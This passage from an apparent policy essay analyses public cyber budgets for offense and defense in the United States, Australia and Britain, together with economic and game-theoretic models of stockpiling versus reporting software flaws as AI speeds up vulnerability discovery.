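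Outsiders will have trouble following the $1 billion further. Congress usually publishes an explanation that ties each sum to a line in the Pentagon's accounts, but it did not publish one for this money. Earlier drafts of the bill required the Pentagon to report how it would divide the money, but that requirement was dropped after the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly advised that parts of it broke the rules for reconciliation bills.

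The 2,660 percent increase in Cyber Command's AI program is arithmetically correct but overstates the growth in the command's AI funding. The $5 million for FY2026 was the command's first request dedicated to AI, and the 2025 law had already provided $250 million for similar work. If the command spends that $250 million evenly until the deadline, its yearly AI funding roughly triples, from about $64 million to about $197 million. The command expects the program to shrink after its peak, to $124 million in FY2028, $50 million in FY2029 and $47 million in FY2030.

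According to Breaking Defense, the program would support offense by helping to choose targets and plan missions faster, and defense by speeding up the analysis of malicious software. Some of the money would give staff access to large language models on networks at several classification levels, which helps with either task. The published figures do not show how much goes to offense and how much to defense.

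Small sums can now buy considerable offensive capability. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 searching OpenBSD for flaws with Mythos Preview, so 1 percent of the $138 million would pay for about 69 such searches. A state could therefore become much better at finding flaws without a visible change in its cyber budget.

### Sorting the money into offense and defense

The Pentagon's budget categories do not neatly separate offense from defense. Its operations budget pays for training and attacks, but also for defensive "hunt forward" missions, in which American teams search partner countries' networks for intruders. The FY2026 request included $62.5 million for sensors, kits, and other equipment for these searches, with a near-term focus on Guam. Some cybersecurity spending also supports offense, since the encryption it funds protects the orders and intelligence behind an attack.

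Even a single operation can be hard to classify as offensive or defensive. If Cyber Command breaks into a criminal group's servers and shuts them down, it uses offensive methods to protect possible victims. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, reasoned similarly when she told the House Armed Services Committee that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". She cited Chinese groups that place disruptive tools inside American infrastructure and persist after being discovered.

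In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, Ferren doubts that more offense would do much to reduce the threat from a country as capable as China. He also notes that Cyber Command has to support American military operations in Iran and elsewhere, which leaves fewer people to disrupt attacks on domestic infrastructure. Some of the growth in operations funding may therefore go to wartime support, which would not protect American networks in the way Sutton describes.

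For disclosure policy, a more useful test is whether the spending gives an agency a reason to keep flaws secret. A team that breaks into a criminal's servers may need an unpatched flaw, even if its purpose is to protect hospitals, while a team searching an ally's network for intruders does not need one because the ally lets it in. By this test, disruption counts as offense and hunting counts as defense. The published budgets do not separate the two within operations, so they are too coarse for this test.

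### Civilian defense

The case that the United States favors offense is stronger when it rests on civilian defense budgets. The administration's request would cut CISA's budget by about a quarter, while Cyber Command's part of the operations request would grow by more than half. The Cipher Brief article, by Jiwon Ma of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also lists cuts of $40 million to a $200 million Energy Department office that protects the power system and $3 million to the National Cyber Director. Treasury would gain $15 million for work that includes its own cyber capabilities and sanctions.

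The $707 million cut was a proposal, and Congress can reject it. Members of both parties had been ready to give CISA about $2.6 billion before a dispute over immigration enforcement disrupted the budget of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. Ma notes that lawmakers from both parties rejected large cyber cuts in earlier years. Even $2.6 billion would not quickly restore the agency's capacity. Ferren reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce, and replacing experienced staff is harder than restoring funding.

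The total for all civilian agencies has fallen less. GovWin IQ, a market research service for government contractors, takes the $12.2 billion from a White House budget office table and reports increases at some agencies and cuts at others. The Biden administration requested about $13 billion for the same purpose for FY2025, so the total has fallen by about 6 percent in two years, before inflation. The total includes CISA's funding, and most of it protects the agencies' own systems.

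The civilian total and the Pentagon's cybersecurity request add up to $24.3 billion for defense, more than three times the $7.7 billion for operations. The published federal figures therefore do not support a general claim that the United States spends more on offense. But they show that spending on offense is growing faster, and that the agency meant to help everyone else defend themselves faces a cut.

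Government decisions can weaken cyberdefenses without appearing in a cyber budget. Ferren notes that the administration withdrew minimum cybersecurity requirements that had cost the government little but made telecommunications companies spend more on protection. Defense One reports warnings from health groups that the 2025 law's cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, would slow rural hospitals' work on their cyberdefenses. If those warnings are right, the law that provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations would also weaken rural hospitals' defenses, though nobody has yet measured the effect.

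### The claim that 90 percent goes to offense

Citing senior intelligence officials, Reuters reported in March 2017 that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offense. Rick Ledgett, then deputy director of the NSA, confirmed the figure and agreed that it was lopsided. People still cite it, but it is based on a broad definition of offense and an unclear definition of defense.

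Reuters' category of offense included penetrating adversaries' computers, listening to communications and developing ways to disable infrastructure, so it grouped routine electronic spying with sabotage. Including spying is reasonable when the question is who benefits from unpatched flaws, but much of it does not require breaking into a computer.

The 90 percent figure for offense cannot be right if defense includes everything the government spends on cybersecurity. The Obama administration requested $19 billion for cybersecurity for FY2017. If that were the other 10 percent, offense would have cost $171 billion, more than twice the American intelligence budget of about $73 billion that year. Reuters also mentioned a narrower figure for defense, the roughly $1.5 billion that the first Trump budget proposed for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security. If that was the 10 percent,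 offense would have cost about $13.5 billion, which is plausible.

Reuters also cited a secret intelligence budget that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It allotted 8 percent of about $50 billion to cybersecurity and 72 percent to gathering strategic intelligence and fighting violent extremism. Those shares also have a ratio of nine to one, but the 72 percent included satellites and human spies, so it doesn't measure offensive cyber spending. The officials may have had better figures, but they did not publish them.

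The offensive share in the latest budget requests also depends on definitions. Comparing the Pentagon's $7.7 billion for operations with CISA's $2 billion alone puts it at 79 percent. Counting the Pentagon's cybersecurity money and the rest of the civilian total as defense too reduces it to 24 percent. Both calculations wrongly treat all operations as offense and leave out the intelligence agencies' main budgets, and neither shows whether defense is underfunded. The 79 percent figure better measures how much the government spends on helping the public defend itself, while the 24 percent figure better measures how it divides its cyber spending overall.

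### Military AI and the institutes that test it

Cyber programs are a small part of what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI. The FY2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. Of this, $46.0 billion would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers, with extra commercial capacity when needed. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would share it. The same computers could search foreign software for flaws to exploit or American software for flaws to fix, so whether this spending favors offense or defense depends on how they are used.

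Much of this money is uncertain. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that $350 billion of the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request is mandatory funding, which depends on Congress passing another reconciliation bill. That part includes the entire AI Arsenal, without which the AI request falls to $12.5 billion. Defence Blog, a military news site, found a related $4.2 billion mandatory line in the Pentagon's procurement documents. Congress had provided nothing for it in the previous two years. The documents do not itemize the sum or name the agency that would run the program, and it is unclear whether the $4.2 billion is part of the $46.0 billion.

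The Pentagon requests $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems, a total of $74.6 billion. These two figures already include the $53.6 billion requested for a program called Drone Dominance, so adding it separately would count that money twice.

The overview book describes the $20.6 billion in counter-drone money in two ways. One chapter presents it as defense against drones, but another includes one-way attack drones, unmanned combat aircraft and a refueling drone in the same figure. One of the descriptions must be wrong or incomplete. A reader who trusted the first would see a large shift to defense, up from $3.9 billion in FY2026, and would overstate defense spending by an unknown amount.

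Public spending on testing AI for dangerous capabilities is far smaller. For FY2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, about $125 million at the time. The Pentagon's AI request for FY2027 is 5,850 times the US amount, or 1,250 times if the next reconciliation bill fails.

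These ratios compare different years and very different purchases. Data centers are expensive, while an institute can test a model on a company's computers with a staff of about a hundred. The Pentagon's spending on testing is a fairer comparison. The 2025 law gave the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the ranges and laboratories where the military tests its own equipment, $124 million to improve its AI capabilities, 12 times the sum for the civilian institute. The law gave the center another $250 million for a digital test environment.

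### Australia and Britain

Australia has been unusually open about its aims for offense and defense, but not about how it divides the money between them. In 2022 the government announced REDSPICE, a ten-year, A$9.9 billion program to expand the Australian Signals Directorate. The government promised to triple the agency's offensive cyber capability and to double its searches for intruders in networks. Those targets imply that offense will grow faster than this kind of defense, but not that it will receive more money. The program also pays for AI and for computing that serves both offense and defense.

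The government's 2023 cyber security strategy for businesses and the public provided A$587 million in new funding through 2030, or about A$84 million a year. REDSPICE averages A$990 million a year, but some of that pays for defense, so the gap between spending on attack and spending on civilian protection must be smaller than those figures suggest.

British figures have the opposite problem, because they define defense broadly. In its 2022 cyber strategy, the government counted £2.6 billion over three years for "cyber and legacy IT", which includes replacing old computer systems. Outdated machines are a security risk, as infections in English hospitals showed in 2017, but departments would eventually have had to replace them anyway. The strategy gave no figure for the National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations and was funded separately.

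### What classification hides

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's cyber totals include classified programs, whose details usually go to Congress in a classified annex. The public can therefore see the total and its broad parts, but not how much is spent on finding flaws or on writing or buying exploits. Public details can also arrive late. GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights* (2025) reports that the Pentagon held back all but the most basic details of its FY2026 technology and cyber plans until about three months after its first budget release.

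Totals also vary with the way the Pentagon counts. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*, an early account of the FY2027 request, gave $11.3 billion for cyber-related activities, compared with the later figure of $20.5 billion. The difference probably reflects what each document included. Measured against the previous year's $15.1 billion, the early figure is a 25 percent cut and the later one is a 36 percent increase.

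The largest gap in the public figures is the intelligence budget. The government publishes only a yearly total for its national intelligence program, $76.5 billion in FY2024, and not each agency's share. If a tenth of that money paid for breaking into foreign computers, it would come to $7.7 billion, as much as the Pentagon's entire request for cyber operations, though the two sums might overlap because part of the Pentagon's operations money goes to the NSA. If the share were a fifth, it would come to $15.3 billion, and adding the Pentagon's operations request could bring spending on offense close to the $24.3 billion for defense. The United States spends more on defense according to the published figures, but secret spending could narrow the difference or, if it were large enough, reverse it.

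China and Russia publish no comparable breakdown of their spending on cyber operations, so nobody can use public budgets to check whether American spending on offense is high or low compared with that of its main rivals.

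## How much to spend on each side

A state gets the most from a fixed budget when the last dollar it spends on defense does as much good as the last dollar it spends on offense. If one does more good, moving money toward it improves the result. Public budgets do not show how much good the last dollar does, so readers cannot tell from them whether a state has found the best split. Simple models can still explain why governments might miss that split and how a rival's choices change it.

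### An invented budget of $10 billion

Suppose a ministry has $10 billion a year to divide between offense and defense. All the figures here are invented. Without any defense, cyberattacks would cost the country $40 billion a year, and spending D billion on defense cuts that loss to 40e^(−0.2D) billion. Spending O billion on offense brings benefits, mainly intelligence, worth 10(1 − e^(−0.2O)) billion. Each extra dollar on either side achieves less than the one before, because the ministry funds the best projects first.

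The last dollar on defense saves 8e^(−0.2D) dollars, and the last dollar on offense earns 2e^(−0.2O) dollars. Setting these equal gives

D − O = ln(4)/0.2 ≈ 6.9.

Since D and O add up to 10, the ministry should spend about $8.5 billion on defense and $1.5 billion on offense.

Suppose the ministry counts only a quarter of the loss, because the rest falls on companies and households outside its accounts. Defense then seems to protect only $10 billion, the two sides look equally valuable, and the ministry spends $5 billion on each.

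| Defense / offense | Remaining loss | Gain from offense | Loss minus gain | Last dollar on defense saves | Last dollar on offense earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5bn / $1.5bn | $7.4bn | $2.6bn | $4.7bn | $1.47 | $1.47 |
| $5bn / $5bn | $14.7bn | $6.3bn | $8.4bn | $2.94 | $0.74 |

The even split leaves the country $3.7 billion a year worse off, but the ministry has no reason to notice because it counts only part of the loss. By that count, the last dollar spent on defense saves 74 cents, the same amount that the last dollar spent on offense earns. Since both return less than a dollar, the ministry would even conclude that its budget was too large and that $6.9 billion was enough. With the whole loss counted, the right budget is $13.9 billion, including $10.4 billion for defense. Undercounting the loss therefore reduces both the total budget and the share that goes to defense.

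Counting only a quarter is not extreme. The American companies among the largest known victims of the NotPetya attack reported $1.34 billion in losses, or 13 percent of the White House estimate of the total damage.

In the same example, if AI doubles both the potential loss and the value of offense, the best split stays the same. If it doubles only the potential loss, the whole $10 billion should go to defense. If a shortage of people to repair flaws makes each defensive dollar half as effective, the best split shifts toward defense, with $9 billion for it and $1 billion for offense, because so much loss remains to prevent. The remaining loss more than doubles, to $16.3 billion, so removing the shortage would be worth far more than adjusting the split.

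### Why defense tends to get too little

Much of the harm from a computer break-in falls on people other than the computer's owner. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concludes that private firms may therefore rationally invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society.

A company that expects to pay only a few dollars per stolen record has little reason to weigh any harm beyond that. The 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit bureau, is an example. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) recounts that an internal audit had found eight serious weaknesses in the company's patch management years before the attack. Equifax did not carry out the audit's recommendations in time. When it later patched a publicly known flaw, it missed one old web application, and attackers took records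 on about 148 million Americans. The company paid at least $380 million to compensate users, or about $2.57 per person, though nobody knows what the theft cost each victim.

In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, safety may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort (the "weakest link") or on the largest (the "best shot"). In each case, people may put in less effort because others share the benefit.

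Suppose ten companies share a network that is only as safe as its least protected member. Nine of them spend $3 million each on security, and the tenth spends $1 million. The nine get no benefit from the last $2 million each of them spent, and if they expect this, they will cut back. A $2 million grant to the tenth company would make $18 million of the others' spending effective. A government that counts only the benefit to the tenth company would probably reject the grant.

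Finding flaws for defense is closer to a best shot, since one good report to Microsoft can protect every Windows user who installs the patch. Government is a natural funder of this work because no single user would pay for it. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion in private cyber defense spending for 2025, nearly nine times the $24.3 billion in American federal requests. A modest public program that leads companies to spend their own money better could therefore do more good than a large one that protects only government networks.

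An agency that receives $100 million for exploits gains the access itself and can describe its successes to ministers in secret briefings. Defense succeeds when attacks do not happen, and its benefits are spread across thousands of organizations that do not lobby together. When one agency does both jobs, this imbalance can affect its priorities. *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, by Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, points to a potential conflict of interest in asking American intelligence agencies to break into foreign systems while securing domestic ones. These incentives make it likely that defense is underfunded, but they do not prove it.

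### Two states that can stockpile or defend

The invented ministry had no rival, whereas *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models two hostile states that use the same software. One of them finds a flaw and either reports it, so that the maker fixes it for everyone, or stockpiles it. If it stockpiles the flaw, the other state may find it too and face the same choice. Neither state knows whether it found the flaw first.

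Reporting gives both states a payoff of 0. A flaw that only one state holds adds 1 to that state's payoff and subtracts 1 from the other's. An open flaw also harms the public in each country, because criminals can use it, and Moore and colleagues call this harm δ and let it range from 0 to 1. If both states stockpile the same flaw, their threats cancel out and each loses δ.

Take two equally skilled states, A and B. In this model there is a one-in-four chance that only A finds the flaw, a one-in-four chance that only B does, and a one-in-two chance that both do. Suppose B stockpiles everything. If A also stockpiles, it gains 1 − δ in the quarter of cases where only A has the flaw, but suffers δ in the half where both have it, which reporting would have prevented. Stockpiling pays if

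(1 − δ)/4 ≥ δ/2, or δ ≤ 1/3.

Both states therefore stockpile when the public harm is less than a third of the value of an exclusive flaw. Above that level, one state reports and the other stockpiles, and the model does not determine which.

If the two states differ in skill, the weaker one stops stockpiling flaws at a lower level of public harm, δ. Let p be the chance that A finds the flaw before B, so that B's chance is 1 − p. Both states stockpile only if δ is at most p/(2 − p), A's limit, and at most (1 − p)/(1 + p), B's limit. If A is twice as skilled as B, p is two-thirds, A's limit is 0.5 and B's is 0.2. When δ is 0.3, B reports the flaws it finds and A stockpiles its own.

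The two states never settle on both reporting, except in the borderline case where δ equals 1. If B reports everything it finds, A can stockpile safely, because either B misses the flaw and A has it alone, or B finds it too and gets it fixed. This result, the most discouraging in the paper, depends on the assumption that δ cannot exceed 1. If an open flaw harms the public more than an exclusive flaw is worth, reporting is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that counts only a quarter of the harm may wrongly conclude that the harm is no greater than the flaw's value.

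Moore and colleagues also tried a version in which the chance of rediscovery, r, does not depend on skill. For equally matched states, their game then implies that both stockpile as long as δ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 + r):

| Chance that the rival also finds the flaw | Highest public harm at which both states stockpile |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median) | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 12.7% (the corrected Harvard figure) | 0.77 |
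| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

Moore and colleagues thought the rate was about 10 percent for Windows and might be close to 100 percent for the notoriously insecure systems that control refineries and power grids. If AI models make rediscovery common, even rivals should have little reason to stockpile flaws. The game somewhat overstates this effect because it assumes that the maker fixes a reported flaw immediately, leaving no patch gap for attackers to exploit.

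In another game, the states go on to attack. If both hold the same flaw, whichever strikes first wins, and the game no longer counts harm to the public. A state as skilled as its rival then reports the flaw only if it expects the rival to strike first more than three times in four. Moore and colleagues used this game to suggest why Russia was pushing for a treaty against offensive cyber operations, which the United States resisted. Compliance would be hard to verify, so under such a treaty the United States might report its flaws while Russia kept attacking.

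Both games leave out retaliation, failed attacks and third countries, any of which could change the result. But a larger defensive budget would not solve the problem in them, because even if each government funds defense generously, it may gain by keeping the next flaw it finds secret.

### Whether to match a rival's spending

In a security dilemma, one state arms itself for safety, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) summarizes political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because each side then has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Cyber budgets fit the dilemma fairly well because a foreign government cannot tell whether American spending on AI computing is meant for attack or defense.

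In the hypothetical budget, a rival's build-up is mainly a reason to spend more on defense. If it raises the country's potential loss from $40 billion to $60 billion, the best split shifts to $9.5 billion for defense and $0.5 billion for offense. Matching the rival's offensive spending would make sense only if the ministry's offense deterred or disrupted the rival's attacks, and in the basic example it does neither.

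An arms race may also depend on mistaken beliefs. *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, an article in a Yale journal, argues that exaggerated warnings, such as Defense Secretary Leon Panetta's 2012 warning of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", lead people to overestimate the advantage of attacking. A government that makes this mistake may spend on offense because it thinks defense is hopeless. However, warnings about AI in 2026 rest on much better evidence than Panetta had, since models have found and exploited flaws in widely used software.

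Making attack easier does not always leave states worse off, according to one model. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense is much easier, because small forces are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when offense is much easier, since war is likely, but those wars tend to be short and cheap. The worst case is in between, where states pay for large forces to deter attack and the wars that do break out are large. If the result carries over to cyber operations, a country that gradually improves its defenses could go through a more expensive period before it becomes safer. The result may well not carry over, since the model is about wars between states, whereas most cyber operations are theft or spying that never leads to war.

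### When more spending helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose the defender's software contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If the two sets of discoveries are unrelated, and defenders fix everything they find, the attacker is left with

S = A(N − D)/N

usable zero-days. When both sides find the same number, S first rises and then falls, with a peak when each has found half of the flaws. At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. At high levels the defender has found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, in which a defender with few troops leaves gaps along the front but one with enough troops can cover all of it.

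Their formula assumes instant repair. The table, for software with 1,000 flaws, adds a case in which defenders repair only one in eight of the flaws they find, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November 2026:

| Flaws each side finds | Left for the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Left for the attacker if they repair one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 |
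| 500 | 250 | 469 |
| 800 | 160 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 875 |

In this model, more searching by both sides eventually helps the defender, but only if defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find. If they repair one in eight, more searching always helps the attacker. The one-in-eight figure may be too low for the long run, but it suggests that for now a state could fund equal searching on both sides and still make its citizens less safe.

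Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated flaw discovery was ambiguous. Better tools increase the number of flaws both sides find, which favors attackers at first. But if everyone's tools find the same flaws, fewer are left that only the attacker knows about. In Unit 42's tests, different AI models mostly found different flaws, so defenders cannot yet count on this effect. The formula leaves out the new flaws that come with new code. Defenders would have to find and fix flaws faster than programmers add them.

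These scaling effects complicate the rule about the last dollar, which is reliable only when each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Suppose a piece of software has five usable flaws, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each, and one is enough to get in. Repairing the first flaw lowers the attacker's chance of success from 97 to 94 percent, while repairing the last lowers it from 50 percent to zero. A ministry that tested only a small repair program would conclude that repair was a poor investment, so in such cases it has to compare the total results of small and large programs.

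All of this assumes that defenders respond to the threat, and Murphy and Stone argue that many do not. They describe "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

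Such neglect was often a reasonable bet, according to Murphy and Stone, because skilled attackers were scarce and small targets were not worth their time. If an attack costs $20,000 in skilled labor and brings in $5,000 on average, nobody launches it. If an AI agent can do the same work for $1,000, the company becomes a profitable target without having changed anything. AI also lets less skilled people attack, and makes it harder for investigators to identify attackers from their habits and reused tools.

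Murphy and Stone's 2025 argument was a forecast. The rise in exploited flaws that Google recorded in 2026 fits it, but the published counts do not separate small organizations from well-defended ones. Their strongest point is that a country's total defensive spending can rise quickly while the organizations most likely to become targets spend almost nothing.

### Which defenses to buy

Three models from 2026 help with the question of what defensive money should buy, though none of them uses measured data on government spending.

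In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) considers one attacker and one defender who both invest in AI. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and finds ways around existing defenses. The more defenses the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains from getting around them, so one effect of defensive spending is to raise the return on offensive AI. Bono calls the defenses' lost effectiveness the adversarial discount.

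He then asks how the balance changes when a defender has many places to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Let N be their number. Let α be the amount by which a first unit of AI strengthens the attack, and E the amount by which it strengthens the defense when there is only one place to protect. The remaining quantity, γ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a warning in one place helps to detect attacks in the others. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings, the first unit of offensive AI has R times the effect of the first unit of defensive AI, where

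R = αN/[E(1 + γ(N − 1))].

A value of R below 1 favors the defender. With invented values of 1 for α, 5 for E and 20 for N, the number of places to protect, R is 4 if warnings are never shared between places and 0.2 if they are fully shared. Modest sharing lowers R substantially, to about 1.4 when γ is 0.1 and 0.7 when γ is 0.25. With full sharing, R does not depend on N.

R compares effects but not costs, and Bono treats sharing as free, so the model cannot be used to work out how much a state should spend on sharing. Judging by the model, connecting defenders' warnings may do more than buying each of them better tools. No organization can connect those warnings alone when the pattern is visible only across many victims. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that companies will therefore spend too little on shared warnings and too much on private protection that only pushes attackers toward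 someone else.

The claim that companies overspend on private protection seems to conflict with Murphy and Stone's account of companies neglecting it. Both could be right about different firms, since a large bank may spend too much while a small supplier does almost nothing. Overspending also depends on attackers having to choose among targets. If AI makes attacks so cheap that criminals can attack everyone, protecting one company no longer diverts them to another, and neglect becomes the larger problem.

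Speed of response is the other main choice. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems, although the structure of their model could apply to other software. A Stackelberg model is one in which one player commits first and the other reacts. Here the defender first chooses m, the rate at which it finds and fixes flaws before a break-in, and μ, the rate at which it ends a break-in once one has started. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up when

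mμ ≥ vr/c,

where v is its gain for each unit of time inside the system, r its success rate per unit of effort and c the cost of that effort. AI that halves the cost of attacking doubles the level of protection needed to stop it. A defender can reach that level with better discovery, faster response or both.

Full deterrence may not be worth buying. The defender should spend on each activity until the last dollar prevents a dollar of loss, and it may be cheaper to put up with some attacks. Majumdar and Chavan calculated the best policy for a range of attack costs, all in artificial units. They compared it with the best a defender could do if it could improve only discovery:

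| Cost of attacking | What the defender should buy | Expected time compromised | Expected time if it can buy only discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Faster response only | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | Discovery and faster response | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | Enough of both to deter attack | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or more | Nothing extra | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are very cheap, the defender cannot afford to prevent them and does best to shorten them. In the first row, shortening attacks reduces total cost, including losses, from 6.57 to 4.10. A state that expects AI to make attacks much cheaper should consider paying for incident response teams and reliable backups as well as AI scanners. The exact crossover points depend on invented parameters, and the model assumes that attackers know how good the defenses are.

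Majumdar and Chavan also show why it matters how many attacks each repair blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks in 20 families of 50, and testers find one at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack they found, blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If each repair blocks the whole family, it takes about 72. Money spent redesigning software to block a whole family of attacks can therefore do far more than the same money spent on individual patches, as long as the redesign covers the whole family.

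The remaining choice is who gets new capabilities first. Landolt and colleagues model an AI company that decides when defenders and attackers receive its latest model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each step succeeds with some probability per week, which depends on the AI model in use. The average time for a step is one divided by that probability, and adding up the steps gives these times when both sides have the same model:

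| Model both sides use | Weeks until defenders release a patch | Weeks until attackers have an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |

Better AI models speed up both sides, but attackers gain more and overtake defenders with Claude Opus 4.5. A released patch still takes about nine weeks to reach all users, and AI does not shorten that time in the model. In the full game, giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of GPT-4o raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round but leaves defenders' overall losses almost unchanged.

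With a head start, defenders finish before attackers on average, instead of after them. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers have only Opus 4.6, defenders release a patch after an average of 10.2 weeks, while attackers need 11.7 weeks. For the release of Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks when two flaws are at stake. For each new model, some head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations.

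The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the number of days. The weekly probabilities are estimates from one language model playing five experts, and they imply much slower work than real incidents, such as the BeyondTrust flaw, which attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure. The analysis also assumes that attackers have no other source of AI, but open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in four to seven months. A 168-day head start would take up most or all of that time.

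For a government, this means giving hospitals, software makers and maintainers early access to a strong model could be worth more than buying the same model for everyone later. But the game has no player that both protects its own country and keeps software flaws secret to use in attacks, as the NSA may do. If an agency uses its head start to stockpile flaws, the public benefits less from early access than the game implies.

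### What offense can contribute

In the hypothetical budget, even a ministry that counts every loss spends $1.5 billion on offense. Supporters of giving offense a larger share argue that it helps gather intelligence, deter attacks, and disrupt attackers before they reach their targets.

The strongest case for spending on offense is intelligence. Governments want to know what hostile states plan, and breaking into a network can reveal it with little risk to soldiers or spies. Some of that knowledge also protects the public, because an agency that watches foreign hackers can warn their next victims. Offensive skill can also help with defense. Moore and colleagues note that the NSA lent its expertise to Microsoft during the development of Windows 7 and to Google to help protect Google's networks.

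Secrecy makes it hard to judge how much to spend on each side. According to Moore and colleagues, the Allies let some German attacks succeed during the Second World War to hide that they had broken German codes. The people able to judge whether such a sacrifice was worthwhile are usually the ones running the program. A former NSA employee's praise for the intelligence from EternalBlue is good evidence that the access was valuable, but no public evidence shows how much the agency would have lost by relying on its other sources. Each increase in access is also worth less than the one before. In the invented example, the first $1 billion spent on offense earns $1.8 billion, and the fifth earns $0.8 billion.

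Deterrence is harder to demonstrate. Moore and colleagues' stockpiling game gives it limited support, since a clearly weaker state is more likely to report flaws than to stockpile them. They suggest that superiority might bring a kind of stability, a "cyber Pax Romana". But the weaker state in their game reports flaws because it fears for its own public, and they concede that its restraint may matter little because it finds few flaws anyway.

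Offensive capability has a mixed record as a deterrent. American offensive skill was well known by 2017, but it did not prevent WannaCry, which the US government attributed to North Korea, or Russia's NotPetya. These failures don't prove that deterrence never works, because deterred attacks leave no trace. Bono adds that a state attacking a very valuable target will usually change its methods instead of giving up. Exploits also make poor threats, because showing one to a rival helps the rival fix the flaw.

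The threat of punishment can deter attackers without the use of exploits. Murphy and Stone argue that fear of arrest has deterred many criminals, and that governments sometimes restrain domestic hackers to avoid trouble abroad. They cite reports that the Russian government was displeased with the group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. This deterrence depends on identifying the attacker, which AI may make harder, so funding investigators could be a better use of money than building a larger stockpile of exploits.

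Disruption can help victims who would never protect themselves. If an agency takes over the servers that control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, it helps all the computers' owners at once, including the slowest to patch, which addresses Varian's weakest-link problem. But disruption worked best when skilled attackers were few and slow to rebuild, and AI agents that can set up new servers and write new tools reduce that advantage. The Pentagon's account of Chinese groups that persist after being discovered suggests that determined states recover quickly.

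In the invented budget, the best level of offensive spending depends on how effective disruption is. If a dollar of offense prevented a quarter as much loss as a dollar of defense, on top of its other benefits, the best offensive spending would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.6 billion. If it prevented half as much, the best figure would be $4.4 billion, and at about 56 percent an even split would be best. Offense can also add to the loss, through leaks and flaws left open at home. If a dollar of offense added a tenth as much loss as a dollar of defense prevents, the best offensive spending would fall from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. Seizing servers with a court order, or through vulnerabilities that are already public, avoids much of this added loss because the agency has no secret flaw to protect.

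## Dangerous AI capabilities that no patch can fix

Paying for repairs and requiring people to report flaws both make sense for software because somebody can fix it. The FreeBSD flaw could be reported to known maintainers and removed with a stricter length check, and one patch could protect every server that installed it. With other dangerous AI capabilities, there may be nobody to report to and nothing to repair. Lawfare expects some of them to be harder for governments to handle than Mythos Preview was.

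### When a report leads to a repair

Reporting a flaw does the most good under these conditions:

- The finder knows who can fix it.
- The fix is cheap and removes the problem completely.
- The fix can reach everyone at risk.
- The finder can warn the fixer without also helping attackers.
- The holder's own side is at risk, so a state that stays silent endangers its own people.

Software meets these conditions imperfectly, since maintainers fall behind on repairs and some users run systems too old to patch. Other capabilities fall much further short:

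| Condition | Software flaw | AI help with biological weapons | Autonomous weapons | AI-run influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fixer | The maker | Health agencies and drug makers, in part | Nobody in particular | Platforms, on their own sites |
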